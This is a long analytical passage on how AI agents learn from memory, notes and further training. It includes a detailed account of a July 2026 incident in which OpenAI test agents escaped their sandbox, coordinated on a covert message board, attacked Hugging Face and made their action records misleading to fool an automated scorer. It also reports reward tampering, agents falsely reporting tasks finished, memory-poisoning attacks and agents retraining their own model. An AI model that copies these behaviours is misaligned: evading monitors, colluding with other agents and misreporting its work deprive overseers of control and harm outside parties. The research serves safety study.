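Small models sometimes fail to learn even from accurate feedback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that the record of a failed command made small models more likely to issue the same command again. This happens partly because the record contains the command itself, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. The researchers therefore tested ways of editing the context before the next attempt.

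An agent with this weakness would do worse than one whose attempts were independent, because each failure would make it more likely to repeat the same mistake. But the weakness is little evidence of how a highly capable system would behave. The stronger models in McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiments made better use of feedback, and software that edits the context can help a weak model without changing its weights.

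### Experience saved in memory

Notes are the easiest way to carry experience into later sessions, and several experiments have examined how they affect a model whose weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive of these experiments. It covers "self-evolving" agents, which improve through their own activity, and "misevolution" is the paper's term for cases where this goes wrong.

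In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that it drew from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of these requests, and 0.6% of them succeeded. With the notes in its context, it refused only 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. (In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor did what the request wanted.)

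The procedure wasn't meant to teach the agent to write harmful programs. The agent had been repairing ordinary software, and the lessons it saved were about doing that well. However, the experiment compared an agent with no notes to an agent with a context full of coding advice, so it can't show whether the lessons themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about getting programs to work would have had a similar effect. A third group with notes of the same length on another subject would help to settle this. In either case, the damage is easy to reverse by removing the notes, because the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without them.

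A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from its memories to value good ratings over the user's interests. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with the feedback the agent supposedly received. They gave seven leading models a new request along with one of these histories. In one case, the history linked reassurance with good feedback. When a user then reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

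None of the models gave an unsafe response without the histories, but with them about 72% of responses were unsafe on average. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, despite its strong general abilities. The researchers wrote the histories to favour bad habits, so these figures measure how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often ordinary work would produce one. However, the researchers saw similar behaviour when they simulated whole conversations between agents and users.

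One of those simulations followed a customer service agent, built on the older model Qwen2.5-72B, for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it the same kind of test, with ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The likely cause, found in the logs, was that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then started treating refunds as a way to get high ratings.

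Ten requests are too few for a precise measurement, but the timing matters when testing a learning system, because an evaluator who stopped at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The refund looks like a small example of the rare, disruptive input that worried Pacchiardi and colleagues. It also shows that an agent may need little practice to learn something useful. A hostile agent that got away with something once might need no further evidence to try it again.

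Telling agents to treat their memories as references and decide for themselves helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe responses in the histories experiment fell from about 72% to 51%, but neither returned to its original level. This instruction relies on the agent wanting to behave well, so it probably would not restrain an agent that used its notes to pursue a harmful goal.

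Shao and colleagues found problems in the software around the model too. They tested agents built on eight models with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second let it reuse the tool where security mattered. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archive files and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite a system file. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used a sound tool carelessly. It is unclear how much saving the tool contributed to this, since an agent that wrote a new program each time might make the same mistakes.

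The cause was clearer in an experiment on workflows, meaning the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model. An automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find the workflow that scored best on programming problems. The one it selected generated three answers and picked the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the step that picked an answer favoured detail and so chose detailed harmful programs over vague or simulated ones. The model's weights had not changed, and someone reading the workflow would have had no obvious reason to object to it.

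### Two weeks with agents that remember

These experiments used short tasks and artificial histories. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday use. It studied six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messages, files and scheduled tasks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer and could write to a long-term memory file and a daily log, and rewrite its own operating instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents, asked them for help and tried to make them misbehave.

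The researchers documented 11 cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information and damaged the systems they ran on. One disabled its own email program to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another, which is the closest result in these studies to goals spreading through a shared memory.

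Other attacks failed, with agents refusing to forge an email, tamper with data or go along with manipulation. The agents also showed much less initiative than their permissions allowed. They could have made a list of steps and worked through it on a schedule, but they almost never did, and usually asked a person for detailed instructions. Faults in the scheduling software may explain some of this, although the researchers didn't see such independent behaviour after upgrading it either.

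Shapira and colleagues meant the study to find weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They did not run the same agents without memory, so the study can't show how many of the failures depended on it. An agent that obeys a stranger because it can't tell who its owner is would probably do so before it had learned anything.

People outside a company can also add to an agent's memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, describes an attack called MINJA that plants false memories by sending an agent ordinary queries. It succeeded 98.2% of the time. The false memory can influence an unrelated session weeks later. A system that resets to its original memory before each session is immune to this kind of delayed attack.

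In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows to model how systems like GPT-4 and Claude 3 would behave over periods equivalent to 3 to 18 months. In the simulation, drift reduced agents' success at their tasks from 87.3% to 50.6%, and detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. These figures reflect the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how fast real agents drift. Longer studies of real agents would be valuable, and Rath's index of stability, which combines 12 measures such as how consistently an agent chooses its tools, might be useful if applied to those agents' logs.

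### Training that continues

Unlike memory, which changes what a model reads, further training changes the model itself. Shao and colleagues tested several systems that train themselves. In one, called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and updates its weights based on the results. Every model they tested was less safe after self-training, even though the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful.

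When the researchers ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, safety declined gradually, whereas the customer service agent had changed suddenly. A gradual decline is probably easier to catch with regular tests, but this one was harder to repair. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

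Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen and trains on the points where it recently failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

Several of the Absolute Zero models were base models, which have been pre-trained but haven't had the later training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They had less safety training to lose, so their decline may be a poor guide to how a finished product would change. But the effect also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

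Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three small finished models, each with between four and eight billion weights, on a series of harmless subjects. Each model learned from a general set of instructions, then school mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. After every stage, the researchers tried to get harmful answers out of the model.

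Before the four stages of training, the attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Qwen2.5 and 3.2% of the time against Llama 3.1. The table shows the average success rate over those stages, both with ordinary training and with a method that leaves out the most disruptive examples.

| Model | Attacks that succeed after ordinary training | Attacks that succeed after filtered training |
|---|---|---|
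| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 6.0% |

Bach and colleagues calculated a gradient for each example to decide which ones to leave out. If *L* is the model's error on an example, the gradient ∇*L* describes how the error changes as each weight changes, and its length, *G* = ‖∇*L*‖, indicates how strongly training on the example would change the weights. The method first discards examples with unusually high or low error, then keeps those whose *G* is closest to the median. In most of the experiments, it kept a fifth of each batch. Examples with a large *G* did the most damage. They were often questions that called for a very short answer but that the safety-trained model would have answered at length.

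The researchers suggest that high-gradient examples pull a model back towards its state after pre-training. Developers use far more text for pre-training than for safety training, so the effects of safety training may be shallow and easy to undo. Consistent with this explanation, models trained on these examples ended up closer to the pre-trained version and further from the safe one. Evidence from the direction of the gradients was weaker and varied between models.

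The results also varied a lot. For Llama 3.1, the standard deviation was about 22 percentage points, mostly because safety differed between stages. The researchers put the general instructions first partly to make the models less quick to refuse, and this order may have contributed to the loss of safety. Even so, ordinary training clearly made these models easier to misuse, and the filter reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

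A model that loses its refusals becomes more useful to a criminal, but it does not necessarily acquire harmful goals of its own. If a system already has such goals, its refusals mainly restrain the people who use it, so losing them increases the danger from misuse more than the danger from the system itself.

The explanation in terms of layers also suggests that further training would be more likely to erase a harmful goal by accident if the model picked it up late, for example during reinforcement learning, than if it picked it up earlier. None of these experiments measured goals, so this is only a possibility.

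### When narrow training spreads

Ordinary training can weaken a model's good behaviour, but training on bad behaviour can do more harm, because the bad behaviour can spread to unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write code with security holes could also, surprisingly, behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

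A plausible reason is that an update can make bad code more likely by teaching the model a specific habit or by shifting a general tendency, such as carelessness about the user's interests, that already influences many kinds of behaviour. If the general shift fits the training examples just as well, the examples do not prevent it.

Shao and colleagues point out that Betley's team chose the insecure examples deliberately, whereas a self-evolving agent produces its own. But an agent can produce bad examples without anyone intending it, as Cursor's Composer did with its broken commands. If such a narrow habit spread as the one in Betley's experiment did, a flaw in how one task was scored could affect everything the agent did. Cursor's engineers did not report this happening.

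McKee-Reid and colleagues tested a related process, in which a model discovers a trick through feedback, and training then makes the trick permanent. They trained GPT-4o mini on four tasks, from flattery to falsifying a checklist, using only examples in which it had earned a high reward by gaming the task. They then gave it a fifth task that it had not trained on, where it could tamper with the code that calculated its reward.

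The model never tampered with its reward when its training examples came from single attempts. In two of those three runs it did not reach the later tasks, because too few attempts succeeded to supply further training examples. When the examples came from attempts with feedback and reflection, it tampered in two of three runs, although very rarely. In one case it wrote, before acting, that changing the code would "trick the oversight" into giving it a higher score. No one had trained it to change the code, and it was not using feedback during this test, so it had generalized from the milder forms of cheating.

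The experiment had few runs and the events were rare, so it shows that the chain is possible but not much more. Ordinary training would also include many honest examples among the dishonest ones. Still, the experiment suggests why keeping weights fixed might matter even for a model that can learn within a session, because training on the record made the habit last.

### Agents that retrain themselves

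All of this assumes that people decide whether the weights change. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, shows that an agent may decide for itself. Its experiments used an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

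The application translated plain English into Kelp, a query language that the researchers had invented so that the model could not already know it. For instance, a user might ask for a new column in a table, and the application had to write the command. At first, it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. They did not mention training, but the agent had access to the model's weights, the training tools and the means to deploy a new version.

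The agent worked out that the shared model was the source of the problem, trained it further and replaced the original with the new version, which then powered both the application and all future instances of the coding agent. Several capable models proposed this kind of repair unprompted, though they were less reliable at carrying out every step. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's own code.

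Such a repair can have lasting side effects. In further tests, an updated model memorized sensitive information from its training material and could repeat it without access to the source. Another update removed a refusal that the model had learned. In each case, the change affected every service and agent that used the model.

Irregular's agents were only trying to fix some software, so the experiments are not evidence that a hostile system would choose to retrain itself. By Salib's argument, such a system would have a reason not to, since training might change its goals. But the experiments do weaken the assumption that a fixed system will stay fixed. That depends on its permissions, and a capable agent with enough access can turn itself into a system that learns. People who rent a model from a company that keeps the weights on its own servers face less risk, because their agents can't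 reach the weights. The risk is greater for organisations that run open-weights models themselves and for AI developers whose agents help with training.

Irregular recommends that organisations decide explicitly whether an agent's job includes changing the model, and that they require a separate evaluation and approval before deploying a new version. Training and deploying models may each be legitimate tasks for an agent, but an agent permitted to do both is in effect permitted to change its successors.

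### Starting with a hostile model

None of these experiments compares two copies of a hostile model, only one of which can learn. McKee-Reid and colleagues come closest on capability, because they measured how much feedback helps a model find a dishonest route to a reward. But their models had no goal beyond the task, and nobody was trying to catch them. The work on memory and training measures how a safe model becomes less safe, which a model hostile from the start doesn't need to do.

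Existing benchmarks also provide little evidence. Chu's review groups threats by how long they take to develop. None of the benchmarks it covers tests threats that accumulate across sessions or sit in a model's weights until something triggers them. The review covers security work up to April 2026, so it may omit some relevant alignment experiments.

A direct test would start by training a model to have a harmful goal, such as smuggling a particular file out of a simulated company. Researchers would check that the model tried to do this when it expected to succeed, then put many copies to work in the company under different conditions. Some copies would start every session with the same weights and an empty memory. Others would keep notes between sessions. A third group would also train on records of their own sessions.

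Two more sets of copies would help rule out other explanations. One would carry irrelevant notes of the same length, since Shao and colleagues' coding agent may have changed only because its context was full. The other would be well-behaved models that kept notes and trained in the same way. If these also began to take the file, the researchers would know that learning could cause the theft without the harmful goal.

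Simulated overseers would watch every copy and catch a fixed share of failed attempts, and any copy they caught would be out of the experiment for good. The main result would be the share of copies that eventually got the file out. The change in the success rate from one attempt to the next would be just as informative, because the simple calculations relied on an invented value for it. The researchers should also record how long the copies waited before their first attempt. In a second version, the overseers would repair any weakness a failed attempt exposed.

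The experiment would need more copies of each kind of agent if overseers caught more failures. In the simple model of repeated attempts, with an initial 1% chance of success, learning made a large difference when overseers caught 5% of failures and a much smaller one when they caught half. About ten copies of each kind would probably reveal the large difference. Researchers would need about 350 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

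The researchers would also have to check whether the copies still had the goal. At regular intervals they could save each copy, switch off its learning and put it in a new situation where the goal would make it act differently from a well-behaved model. If the copies that trained on their own work gradually lost the goal, learning would have made them less dangerous in one respect while making them more skilled. If they stopped trying to take the file in the simulated company but took similar files elsewhere, they would have kept the goal and learned to hide it.

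A goal that researchers implant may be shallower than one that develops by itself. Further training could then remove it as easily as it removed refusals in Bach and colleagues' models, and the experiment would make learning look safer than it is. Implanting the goal by several methods, at different stages of training, would show how much this mattered. The model might also recognise the simulated company as a test, and the copies with notes could write that down.

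The comparison between notes and training would have the most practical value. Developers can sell a useful agent with fixed weights, but would find it harder to sell one that forgets everything overnight. If copies with notes stole the file nearly as often as copies that retrained, fixed weights would give little protection unless the operator also erased or inspected the notes.

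## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left a detailed record of what they wrote to one another and how they reasoned, which shows how much separate instances of a model can learn from one another's notes. The incident was not a planned experiment on learning, however, and nobody ran the same agents without a shared memory for comparison.

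Two accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI gave its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It drew on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. The three investigators could not read them all in their six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

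### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

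Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw did not give access to the hidden data. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found that a shared service for installing software also let them leave messages for one another.

Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. They asked for help, shared techniques and divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find out how OpenAI would score their tests. They began with Hugging Face login credentials already exposed on the public internet. Early on July 11, an agent extracted protected data from Hugging Face's servers, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI found that the agents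 went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems, until an alert on July 19 led the company to investigate. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had missed earlier chances. One team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop the run. The leaders who handled a further security incident on July 5 did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

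In the simple model of repeated attempts, learning adds most to the danger when early attempts are weak and overseers rarely stop them. OpenAI was in that position for almost eight weeks, apart from some repairs in early July.

### What the model learned in training

In May, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. On May 12, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the shared software service asking other agents to upload the file. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI believes that this habit grew out of legitimate training, in which agents learned to share work through an approved tool. Some agents without the tool found substitutes, and training reinforced this behaviour.

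OpenAI later searched the records of one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Agents had also become more likely to probe the computers they were running on. For example, one agent had to publish a post with a particular date but had no proper way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the date and received a reward. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique of the company's account, argues that these trends were "not that hidden".

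This learning changed the weights, so the habits could outlast the sessions that produced them. But it happened during training, so a rule against learning after release would not have prevented it. A fixed system and a learning system with the same starting point would both already have these habits on their first day.

### What the agents learned from one another

It is reasonable to assume that the research model's weights were fixed during the incident, because OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, which normally don't change a model's weights. But neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues state whether the weights were fixed. The independent investigation did not cover training, and OpenAI did not stop all training related to the model until July 25.

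The transcripts show the agents reading messages and using what they read, which is enough to explain their progress without any change in the weights. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did this too, and one of them used a credential from the board to read protected data.

The board also preserved knowledge that individual agents lost. An agent's virtual machine sometimes reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that saw its own messages after a reset and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. That agent was much like the imaginary adults in the objection to Byrnes, who forget everything after an hour but take obsessive notes.

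Notes also let one agent continue another's work. The agent that had started the main board was working within a limited budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent the new agent a file of its findings. The new agent saw that the first had already inspected one piece of software, decided not to repeat the work, and went on to organise several large projects.

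Knowledge even passed from one model to another. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model, which OpenAI notes had been through different post-training, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access.

Pooling results makes a plan with several steps much more likely to succeed. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of completing any given step, independently of the others. Without sharing, a single agent has to complete every step, whereas agents that share results can each complete a different one.

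| Steps in the plan | Chance that at least one agent succeeds alone | Chance that the group succeeds by sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 1% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 25% |

These numbers are invented, and real agents running on one model would share many weaknesses. But the attack on Hugging Face did have this structure. One agent found the credentials and the first way to extract data, another ran the first commands on the company's machines, and others continued the attack.

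The agents also got better at concealment by building on one another's work. They believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to make those records misleading. At least 30 agents had managed this in small tests by the end of July 9, and later agents improved the method. Wijk and colleagues found successful tests in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The agents' reasoning was almost entirely about fooling the scorer, with little sign that they wanted to deceive people. Hostile agents could build on one another's work in the same way to deceive human overseers.

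Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. This is a judgement, since there was no comparison group. The agents also wasted much effort by duplicating work, overwriting each other's files and ignoring requests to pause. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period the investigators studied.

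### How the message board came back

On July 4, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which as a side effect deleted every message on the original board. Tests resumed on July 7. By the afternoon of July 8, agents had a new board that carried messages in folder names instead of files.

If an operator erases a system's notes, the system should return to the version its evaluators tested. In one sense that happened here, because the agents lost the information on the old board and had to find a new way onto the internet. But they replaced the board itself in only about a day. Erasing the notes did not change the model's skills or habits, and many agents still had impossible tasks and access to a shared service.

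It is unclear how much the earlier training contributed. OpenAI points out that the research model had trained while the first board existed, and thinks this probably made the idea of a board more obvious to it. But the agent that founded the main July board does not seem to have planned to build one. It found it could create folders and spent about seven hours looking for a way to use this to cheat. It noticed that folder names could carry messages only after concluding that its task was impossible, and then posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board.

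OpenAI could test this by giving the same tasks to a version of the model from before May. If that version built a board just as quickly, general ability would be enough to explain the return; otherwise, habits from training would be the more likely explanation. In either case, erasing a capable system's notes may gain an operator very little time unless the operator also removes the system's means of writing new ones.

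### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent that destroys its own session cannot learn from the mistake, but other agents can if they know what happened. On July 9, one agent tried to make its machine reset. The group hoped a reset would help with a plan to replace the software they had to attack. The agent announced the test on the board, promised to report back and then went silent. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that it was not coming back and posted warnings against repeating the test. Wijk and colleagues found that its transcript ended right after the test. After that, other agents were much more careful about forcing resets.

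Without shared notes, copies of a fixed model could have kept making this mistake one after another, but with the board, a single loss was enough to warn the others. Shutting down one instance therefore does little to stop such a group from learning, and may even teach the others what to avoid. Overseers would have to stop the whole group and remove its shared notes.

Some agents took risks purely to collect information for others. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never learn how the scorer worked and then use that knowledge. Several agents therefore arranged for a message about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped, though a mistake could have spoiled their own submissions. The organisers looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. They also persuaded one agent with a large budget, which reasoned: "Our own utility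 maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Partly because of that reasoning, people dispute whether these were sacrifices at all. Many of the agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating, so they thought they had little to lose. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* discusses this objection. Cotra also says the agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer backed out of a more ambitious test when its turn came, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit.

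It makes little difference to the group's learning whether the agents were generous or had calculated that they had nothing to lose. Their motive would matter more in a hostile group whose members each had something to protect. If Salib is right that copies with the same goal could still be rivals, some might refuse to take such risks.

### Days of work on a false belief

Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent suggested a way to work out the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without attacking the software. According to Cotra's interview, another agent confirmed within four hours of the board's creation that the method worked. Any agent could then have submitted the correct answer and passed.

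Almost none of this helped the agents, because they were trying to get around a safeguard that did not exist. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. The agents spent days trying to get around it, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about it. OpenAI says that this work did not improve their scores.

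Other false beliefs on the board did not last as long. When machines began to reset, some agents blamed a shortage of memory, but the group abandoned this theory after others reported resets on machines with plenty of free memory. One agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and others quickly pointed out that the prediction had failed. The agents could observe resets and compare what they saw, but they could not see the result of a submission because each agent stopped as soon as it submitted.

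The board also helped the false belief spread. The agent that started the board told its successor that the scorer was strict, and the successor then assigned other agents to find ways around the supposed check. Shared notes can spread mistakes as easily as discoveries, especially when nobody can test the claims in them.

In this case, a failure to learn prolonged the harm. If the agents had seen one cheated answer receive a passing score, most would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. They would still have misled OpenAI about the model's abilities, but the damage to outsiders would probably have been much smaller. A misaligned system therefore does not always do less harm when it cannot correct its beliefs.

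However, the result depends on the agents' goal. They wanted passing scores, which they could have got without harming anyone outside OpenAI. If a system's goal required harm, such as disabling a power grid, a false belief that kept it from succeeding would usually protect people. Learning through training might also have caused a different problem, because rewarding passing answers could have taught the model that this kind of cheating works.

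### When agents adopted one another's goals

Agents picked up goals from the board as well as information. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead, although it had learned nothing new about whether the action was acceptable.

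Some agents read the board, described the attack as unethical and refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. But among all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, and none of those agents did.

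Safety researchers had predicted that a harmful goal could spread between instances through shared memory. The incident is a partial example, since agents read about an attack and joined it even though their own instructions did not call for it. But they mostly adopted a new means to their existing goal of passing the test, and there is no sign that the change was permanent. An agent starting a new session without the board would presumably have had the same goals as before.

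### Why the case is unusual

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability to break into software, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, it restored the software and instructions that customers' versions of the model use, which reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. According to the critique of OpenAI's account, the company often treats suppressing the symptoms of misalignment as if it reduced the misalignment itself. That objection is fair if the question is what the model would do when its instructions change, but the reduction still matters a great deal for estimating how often customers would see such behaviour.

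The impossible tasks also made a large difference. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. An agent that could solve its task quickly had little reason to look for help, and one with a small reasoning budget often ran out before it found any.

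The most important difference between these agents and a hostile system is that the agents were pursuing test scores rather than power. They collected credentials and administrator access to help them pass. They were also conspicuous, and their traffic crashed the shared service in early July. A system with long-term harmful goals would have had more reason to hide from people as well as from a scorer. The incident shows what agents can learn from shared notes, but it provides little evidence of how patiently a hostile group would use that knowledge.

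### Competing interpretations

Cotra regards the incident as possibly the clearest warning people will ever get. Six months earlier, the typical known case of reward hacking involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. Compared with those cases, Cotra thinks this one feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The worry is that a later group of agents could secretly keep copies of itself running inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and then recruit each new model the company builds. Cotra expects agents to be able to run such secret copies by early 2027.

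This path to takeover does not require any instance to learn through its weights. The group could save what it discovered, and the company would supply more capable models to use it. This happened on a small scale on July 19, when agents running on one model used what agents running on another had left behind. But to take control of a company, the agents would have to stay hidden for much longer, and the July agents made little effort to hide from people. Cotra acknowledges this, but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

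More sceptical readers think the models were just trying too hard to pass a badly designed test. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this, calling the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and misleading messages from other agents. Sceptics also object that words such as "collective" and "sacrifice" make the agents sound more like people than they are. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* agrees that the agents were pursuing success at their tasks, but presents this as worrying in itself. It argues that training agents to complete tasks gives them a general drive to succeed and to gain abilities that help them succeed.

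The sceptics have a good case about the agents' motives and about how rarely such conditions occur together, but a weaker one about what the agents were able to do. Even if every agent was only following a habit of trying to pass tests, the group combined discoveries from many separate sessions into an attack on a real company. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

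## How well current systems learn, and how long the limit may last

The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned a lot from one another's notes, but they spent days acting on a false belief. Tests that measure learning directly similarly show that today's AI systems improve with experience, but by much less than they could. If this weakness makes a hostile system less dangerous, the protection will last only until developers fix the weakness, and many are trying to.

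### A test of learning on the job

Most benchmarks give a model unrelated problems and average its scores, so they measure what it can already do. A test of learning needs a series of related problems, where early discoveries help with later problems. It also needs facts the model could not have learned in training.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes six such series, one of which uses a database of Amazon product reviews. An agent must answer 40 questions about the database and can send it up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its score on a question is the share of those queries it did not need. The researchers gave the tables and columns obscure names, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that works this out early should need far fewer queries later. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat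 columns, so the agent also has to notice which of its lessons no longer apply.

A strong model might score well throughout without learning anything. The researchers therefore run each system twice, once with everything it has accumulated and once with its memory wiped before every question. They call the difference between the two scores the gain. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the gain by the most the system could have gained:

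normalised gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ is the average score with memory, *r*₀ is the average without it, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest average possible. Suppose an agent needs nine of its 15 queries without memory and six with it. Its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the highest possible score is 1, its normalised gain is 0.2/0.6, or about 33%.

This is close to the comparison between a fixed system and a learning one, except that the agents are doing ordinary work and nobody is trying to stop them.

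### What the scores show

The best result in the paper came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. Its normalised gain was 25.4%, meaning it made about a quarter of the possible improvement. When the same model had to rely on a notepad it kept itself, it gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, gained only 8.6%, although it was the most expensive system in the study.

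*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk about the benchmark, gives examples of how systems fail. In a sales task, a model lowered its forecast after feedback showed it was too high, and then feedback showed the new forecast was too low. A person would probably have tried something in between, but the model returned to its first forecast. In an epidemiology task, a system with a notepad dismissed some relevant definitions as belonging to a different study. In the database task, models often kept false early beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

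A hostile agent with these habits would be slow to notice that its overseers had fixed a weakness, much as the tested systems were slow to adapt to the altered database. But the tasks were only of medium length, as Asawa accepts, and developers have since released stronger models.

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tested some current agents. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The weights stay frozen, but the agent keeps its notes and other saved state. Claude Code running Opus 5 did best, passing 47.67% of all assignments and completing all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each passed 33.17% using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

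These figures are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. An agent that learned nothing and passed three-quarters of the assignments it reached would pass about 46% of the total and complete 24% of the tasks, almost exactly the leader's results. If later assignments are harder, though, a steady pass rate could hide some learning. The exam also tested giving agents an explanation and a second try after they failed an assignment. This raised completion rates by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but it measures how well agents correct a fresh mistake, not how well they remember the lesson months later.

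*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this kind of testing to AI research. An agent works through a series of machine-learning projects. For each one, it runs experiments and chooses its best solution within a fixed budget. The benchmark measures how experience from earlier projects changes where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does. This matters because an agent that became better at AI research with practice might help remove the limits on its own learning.

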